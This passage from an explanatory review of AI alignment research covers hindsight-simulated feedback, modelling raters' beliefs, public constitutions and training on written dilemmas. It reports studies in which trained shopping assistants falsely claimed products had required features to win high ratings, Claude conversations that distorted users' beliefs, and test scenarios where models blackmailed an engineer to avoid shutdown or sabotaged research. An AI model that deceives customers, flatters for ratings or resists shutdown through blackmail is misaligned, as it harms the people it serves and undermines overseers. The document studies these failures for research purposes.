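|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | The same, with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After training on immediate feedback, the assistants satisfied their simulated customers almost perfectly but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. PPO harmed customers more than DPO did, perhaps because it keeps searching for new replies with a high predicted reward. An assistant can't average a utility of 1, because the best possible score is 0 when nothing in the shop meets the customer's requirement, so a utility of 0.18 is better than it looks.

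In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied these false claims by varying the information the assistant had about the cheapest item. The item was listed as having the required feature, listed as lacking it, or listed without that information. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present in 68% of cases where it was absent, up from 12% before training, and in 85% of cases where the information was missing, up from 21%.

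The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts to estimate its beliefs. They concluded that training hadn't made it much more confused about the facts, but had made its claims depend less on them. The rise was largest where information was missing, which is a bad sign for unfamiliar situations, where information is often missing.

The shop experiments have counterparts in restaurant recommendations and online courses. A diner might require freshly made pasta, and a student might require a certificate. Each description covers eight attributes, each of which can be present, absent or unspecified, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible profiles for every type of restaurant or course. In the published version of *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that hindsight training beat training on immediate feedback in all three settings. The restaurants and courses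 make the result more general, but they test the same kind of error as the shop, a false claim about a listed attribute.

The effects also carried over to other tasks. On one part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback (the usual method) and 58% after hindsight training. On this test, hindsight training avoided the drop seen with immediate feedback but barely improved on the original model.

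### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans online to try the finished assistants. Each person took one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about the products, and decided whether to buy. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the other half one trained with simulated hindsight. They immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

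| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, although one assistant gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the other in none. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

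The study had 200 participants, but its evidence is limited. The researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the results depend on how each assistant happened to do in ten scenarios. Participants worked for about five minutes on a requirement somebody else had given them, and they didn't spend their own money. They also learned the true outcome rather than a simulated one. The study shows that the assistant trained with hindsight served people better, but that assistant's training didn't use human judgments of simulated outcomes.

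To check that the simulated customer was a fair substitute for people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same shop as the majority all ten times, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are still compatible with a true rate of agreement with the majority of about 70%. The majority choice of 30 people is also easier to predict than any one person's choice. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a different task, an AI model predicted individual preferences with only 61.6% accuracy, and concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, language models that play users can also make an agent look more competent than it is, because they are too cooperative and their writing is too uniform.

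As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the *RLHS* experiments. *Machine Bullshit* comes from largely the same researchers and uses the same trained assistants.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

A developer can also try to work out what a rater believed when she gave a rating, instead of changing what she sees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a well-known failure in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developer knew what they believed, their praise would be good evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

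In Lang and Forré's model, a person cares about certain features of what an AI system does, and each feature ω has a value R(ω) to her. The true worth of a piece of behaviour ξ is

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ω) R(ω),

where λ(ω) is how strongly the feature is really present. Her rating uses ε(ω) instead, which is how strongly she believes the feature is present:

rating = Σ ε(ω) R(ω).

Developers who know ε can work out R from her ratings, then combine R with λ to find the behaviour's true value. In the television example, the five stars would count in favour of 8K resolution but not the false claim.

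Sometimes the ratings leave R ambiguous. Suppose a rater always assumes that a ball in the robot's hand is also undamaged, and gives each such clip 10 points. The developer learns that the two features are worth 10 together, but they could be worth 5 each, or grasping could be worth all 10. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot never damages balls, but if it sometimes crushes one, the developer can't tell how bad that is. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs across all the clips cover every combination of features that can occur.

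They don't expect anyone to know a rater's beliefs exactly. A developer could instead use a broader model of those beliefs, if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. It also assumes that the developer knows what the AI system really did (λ). This is easy to check for a robot hand, but it may be the hardest part when a system acts in ways people can't follow.

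Raters can also misjudge what an AI system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a long, safe one. The short route is better for a perfect driver, but a car that has learned to imitate it imperfectly may go over the edge.

A simplified version of their example shows how much the belief matters. A safe move is worth 0. A risky move leads to a second choice, where the right option earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the agent picks the right option with probability p, the risky move is worth

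10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

A rater who thinks that p is 0.8 values the risky move at 6 and prefers it. If p is really 0.4, the move is worth −2, and training on her preference teaches the agent to choose something worse than playing safe. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 could reduce expected reward by up to 10.

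In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that raters often do harm by assuming that the agent will behave perfectly. Raters should usually assume the best agent that training could realistically produce. In a study with people, the researchers changed participants' preferences by priming them to think differently about the agent's abilities. Developers could use such priming to give raters a realistic idea of what an agent can do, but a flattering description could also change the ratings. For an agent in a new kind of market, though, the developer may not know what the agent can do either.

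*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a related idea on simple sums. During training, a label specifies how much the evaluator rewards agreement with a user's answer, whether or not that answer is right. After training, the model gets a label for an evaluator who can't be swayed at all, which is stricter than any evaluator used in training. The researchers can set the evaluator's suggestibility themselves when the task is sums, but somebody would have to measure it in human raters.

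### When the simulator shares the assistant's mistakes

The assistant's own model worked almost as well as the larger one when used as the simulator, with a utility of 0.12 compared with 0.18. This is encouraging, because developers of the most capable systems may have no better model to use. But outcomes in a shop are easy to simulate, because a table of product features determines whether the customer gets what she needs.

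Suppose an assistant advises someone to let AI agents manage her pension, wrongly assuming that such agents won't all sell at once. A simulator built from the same model will probably make the same assumption and show her a comfortable retirement, so she will rate the advice highly. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because the mistake comes from the model's training. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which one language model is both the research agent and the simulator that predicts its results, and warns that the predictions can differ from the real results.

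A simulator can also be right about most things and wrong about the one that matters. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) constructs a case with two options. The first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 30%. Each outcome also includes ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the first option and 90% for the second. If the simulator has to use a single probability for all eleven facts about an option, the best-fitting values are

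(0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16 and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85.

The simulator therefore picks the worse option every time. Real simulators are less crude, but a long and mostly accurate account of a simulated future could still mislead a rater about whether the advice worked.

Developers can avoid simulator errors by using real outcomes. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), AI agents act in a replay of recorded events, and after each simulated day they can learn how their earlier commitments turned out. Researchers can also ask people about their decisions later. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people who had used a chatbot over several sessions whether they regretted their decisions or what they had told it, and found no significant difference in regret between the personalised chatbot and control groups. Neither approach works for a wholly new situation, where a simulated outcome would be most useful.

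### Outcomes that somebody still has to judge

Even an accurate simulation may leave out information the rater needs for a comparison. In one failure reported in the paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and prices were hidden. The assistant trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. Her utility was 770/950 ≈ 0.81, but a rater who sees only the dishwasher she bought will find that its racks adjust and be satisfied. In the study with people, those who bought nothing got no further information, so they also would not have noticed if the assistant had wrongly told them nothing was suitable. Liang and colleagues also tested giving the rater all the hindsight information, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

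The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, the rewards it leaves out can change the total by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for one step. With γ at 0.9, ten more steps reduce this limit by about 65%. A few steps are enough for a television, but advice about a career may go wrong after twenty years, and simulators get less reliable the further ahead they predict.

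An accurate, complete and long enough simulation would show the bicycle seller that her agent mentioned her move, that the buyer's agent passed this on, and that she then got low offers for her furniture. This would correct a factual mistake, because she hadn't known the remark would cost her money. She would still have to decide how much she minds that strangers' software knows she is moving, and whether a better price for the bicycle would have made up for it. If the simulation shows an economy in which every agent can guess every seller's limit, she is reading a vignette about a world nobody has lived in. Her answer may then be as unstable or as sensitive to wording as other answers to vignettes.

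The simulator could also predict how the rater would feel, which might help if she is bad at predicting her own feelings. But then her rating would depend on the simulator's prediction of her reaction, and her reaction is what the developer wanted to learn by asking her.

Hindsight is less useful when the advice has changed the person judging it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a simulated outcome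 might have warned them.

Other users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them. Someone who still believes the theory may look at the outcome and thank the assistant for showing her the truth. In *RLHS*, the rater sees the conversation but the simulator doesn't, so a persuasive conversation can still affect how she judges what followed. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might partly reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, in which case seeing the outcome wouldn't lower the ratings.

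The formula for utility has only one θ, so it treats the person's preferences as fixed. That is reasonable for someone buying a television, but not for someone deciding whether to have a child, because becoming a parent may change what she wants. A simulation can't settle whether θ should then stand for her old preferences or her new ones.

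## Public principles and written dilemmas in language-model training

Raters can judge simulated outcomes for one piece of advice at a time, but a chatbot answers millions of questions that no rater will see. Developers can instead ask people for principles, such as "the AI should not mislead customers", and have a model apply them. A principle also covers cases that nobody thought of when writing it, which could help prepare for situations that are new to everyone, but the model has to work out what the principle means in those cases.

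### A constitution from the American public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to choose rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe turning the answers into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and training a language model on it.

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and could add statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators cut the statements to 275, mainly by removing duplicates,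 nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

The moderators also removed rules that a chatbot of the time could not follow, including "The AI should report illegal activity", which a member of the public suggested in 2023. Removing it made sense for a system that could only write replies. Language models now work as agents that can send emails, so whether they should report a crime has become a practical question.

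To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

A statement with 90% support in each group scores 0.81. One with 99% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller scores only 0.59, although about 85% of all participants agree with it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which would have excluded the second statement.

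They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### Two constitutions, two models

The researchers used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model writes two replies to a prompt and a model then picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. These choices replace human judgments of which reply is less harmful, though people still give feedback on helpfulness. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

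About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

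Some differences between the models matched differences between their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model was two to three percentage points worse at reflecting the political opinions of Americans, from the most conservative to the most liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, as would be expected of a model trained to be impartial. A model can therefore follow the public's principles without reflecting the public's opinions, so a developer has to decide which to measure.

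Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They wrote some of the test prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show what the models could do rather than what they usually did. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how far a trained model follows a particular principle.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of separate principles, with one that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. The 2023 experiment remains a useful example of how to collect principles from the public, but its models are long out of date.

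### OpenAI asks for rankings

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different replies, ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good reply. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec or write rules for it.

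OpenAI also had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might read it differently, and that this one had already been trained on human preference data. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the replies without it.

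Researchers and an automated system then proposed changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated system missed this preference. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the new rules were what they had meant.

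*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria that these participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another is that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, is easier to use but hides the conflicts and favours the majority of participants.

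The researchers tested the criteria on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people. Scores on the criteria predicted which of two replies an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, but a combined ranking is easier to predict than one person's. People had written the criteria for these same prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the criteria would help with a question nobody had foreseen.

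### Interviews about edge cases

Another approach is to ask people about edge cases, unusual situations in which a simple rule might give the wrong answer. A language model can invent these cases during a conversation and choose the next one based on the person's answers.

Suppose the bicycle seller tells a language model that her selling agent should be honest. The model's first question is whether the agent may say, truthfully, that many people have viewed the listing when nobody has made an offer. She says yes. The next question is whether the agent may say this to a buyer who asks if there are other offers. She says no, because the buyer would draw the wrong conclusion. Her answers show that she cares about what buyers come to believe as well as whether each sentence is true. A further question could be whether her answer would change if the buyer were a piece of software.

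Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested five-minute interviews by GPT-4 with 388 people. GPT-4 asked participants which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants judged invented cases, while others answered yes-or-no questions or open-ended ones. A comparison group wrote a short description of their preferences instead.

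Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview or description to predict each person's answers. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. For example, if it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

The interviews generally improved predictions compared with having no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than written descriptions did on all three topics, but the evidence is weakest for the moral question, about stealing bread, which had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants judged the new cases soon after the interview, so the study doesn't show whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

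The email task shows how a general description can mislead. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". A model that applied the written rule would have rejected an address the participant wanted to allow.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, combined interviews with clips of an agent's behaviour. They asked 21 people what it would mean for an agent to act "respectfully" while it picked apples near its neighbours' orchards. The system showed each person a varied set of clips and asked for explanations. It then guessed which features the person was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it picked up rubbish. Finally, it asked about the clips it was least certain about, much as ReQueST selects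 scenes on which its networks' predictions differ.

Blair and colleagues report that the system captured individual views significantly more accurately than simpler methods did, both in this study and in another in which nine people considered dilemmas for self-driving cars. But the system's suggestions may have changed those views. Someone who hadn't thought about rubbish might start to treat it as relevant once the system mentioned it, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences would predict. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions, and saw none. However, the groups were small, and the comparison could have missed changes that cancelled each other out.

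### Principles or cases

Blair's participants differed widely in what they meant by "respectful", even in a toy orchard, which makes the agreement in the 2023 constitution look less impressive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where votes for and against are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, and they concluded that people largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. But two people can both vote for a respectful chatbot even if one wants it to point out their mistakes and the other wants it to keep quiet about them.

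Selecting statements by consensus probably favours vague ones. Almost everyone will vote for "be respectful", but a rule that says exactly when a chatbot should correct a user will lose the votes of everyone who disagrees about when it should. Yet specific rules can be more useful. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made assistants fairly harmless, but specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. For an unfamiliar situation, developers may have to rely on general principles because nobody knows enough to write specific ones.

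Principles can also conflict. If a buyer's agent asks why the bicycle is for sale, a principle of openness supports mentioning the seller's move, but a principle of privacy supports leaving it out. Huang and colleagues collected votes on each principle separately and left such trade-offs to the model. Asking about cases has the advantage that a rater who compares two replies has to make the trade-off herself.

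Judgments of individual cases can miss the effects of repeating a reply many times. OpenAI notes that its participants judged individual prompts without necessarily considering broader effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. A persuasive message may seem harmless when sent to one voter but not when similar messages go to millions. Someone voting on a principle is more likely to think of it as a general policy.

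Written principles are also easier for the public to debate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and discuss a constitution more easily than the choices of paid raters, though it adds that a constitution written by the public involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects minorities only if the sorting of voters picks them out. Suppose a rule would harm the 5% of people who have some disability, and they all vote against it while everyone else votes for it. If they are spread evenly across both groups, the rule still scores

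0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90,

which is far above the cut-off.

Developers could find out what people meant by their principles by having a model apply each one to some strange situations and showing the results to the people who voted for it. If those people disagree about the results, their earlier agreement was only about the wording. Developers could also learn when the model has applied a principle in a way that none of the voters intended. For situations that are new to everyone, though, people would still be judging the results from a description, with all the weaknesses of other vignettes.

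### Does training on dilemmas carry over?

Good judgments about dilemmas help only if a model also acts on them in situations unlike those it trained on. Developers can test this by training a model on one kind of written dilemma and observing its behaviour in another. These tests measure how well the training generalises, but not whether people judged the dilemmas accurately.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at Anthropic. Earlier research had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. They then trained it on different sets of examples. The table gives the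 size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

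The last set is the least like the test. In its examples, Claude advises a user in a chat who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, whereas in the test Claude itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate, broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

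Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, not just see examples of it. The comparison between the first two rows supports this, because the AI behaves well in both sets. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit a relevant part of its constitution.

No panel of human raters judged these dilemmas. Claude wrote the scenarios and the answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution. The experiment therefore can't show whether the constitution's advice is right for a new kind of situation. If the constitution were wrong about something, training that generalised well would spread the mistake to new situations.

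The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large, carefully made set of these texts. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from fictional scenarios. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to solve problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the models differed as expected. In more realistic chats, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests,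 and when all three worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Blackmail was the only chat test on which training on OpenAI's good examples gave clearly better results than training on its bad ones, and it was also the test on which Anthropic's result fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's documents also described a particular character, Claude, and its models then received other training in how to behave. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Its documents explained why the AI made its choice, so giving reasons is apparently not enough by itself.

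In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In a small example from Kutasov's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a test about sabotaging research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

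Lindsey's statement is compatible with Kutasov's results, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most do not. But the statement is a reason not to assume that a model trained on people's verdicts about one set of dilemmas will apply them to another. Developers should test the model on situations very different from those in its training data.

### Language models in place of raters

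Language models already do some of the work of human raters in these projects. Claude decided how to improve its own advice, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked replies for OpenAI. OpenAI says that testing proposed rules required hundreds of thousands of rankings. Collecting that many from people would have been too expensive. Developers might go further and have models predict what people would say about situations that nobody has been asked about.

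There is a reasonable case for using models in place of human raters. Models based on long interviews predicted people's survey answers nearly as often as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A model can also judge thousands of variations of a case, which would tire a human rater. Human raters also lack experience of a situation that is new to everyone, so their first answers are not an especially high standard for a model to meet.

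The main objection is that success on familiar topics may not carry over to new ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people with different backgrounds and preferences. It simulated human answers well for articles and email addresses, but not for the morality of stealing bread. Newer models may do better, but the researchers found the failure only by comparing the model's answers with those of real people. Where no human answers exist, a developer couldn't tell whether the simulation was accurate.

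Using more simulated raters doesn't solve this, because they share a model and so share many of its mistakes. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100. Each simulated rater's error has a shared part, with a typical size of 10 points, and an individual part, with a typical size of 20. The typical error of the average of n raters is then

√(10² + 20²/n).

This is about 22 points for one rater and still 10 for a thousand. The thousand ratings would nearly agree, which could make the developer far too confident in them. Combining several companies' models would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

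Human answers are often missing only because nobody has asked for them. People can read a description of a market run entirely by AI agents and respond to it, even if no such market has ever existed. A developer could put a random sample of the new cases to a few hundred people and compare their answers with the simulated ones. This would show whether the model predicts what people say now, but not whether they would still say it after living in such a market.

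Simulated raters seem most useful for deciding what to ask people. Researchers can use them to test many wordings of a question and find those that might change the answer, or to search for situations in which two popular principles conflict. Mistakes at this stage do less harm because people still make the final judgment. At worst, researchers would usually waste a question or miss a difficult case.
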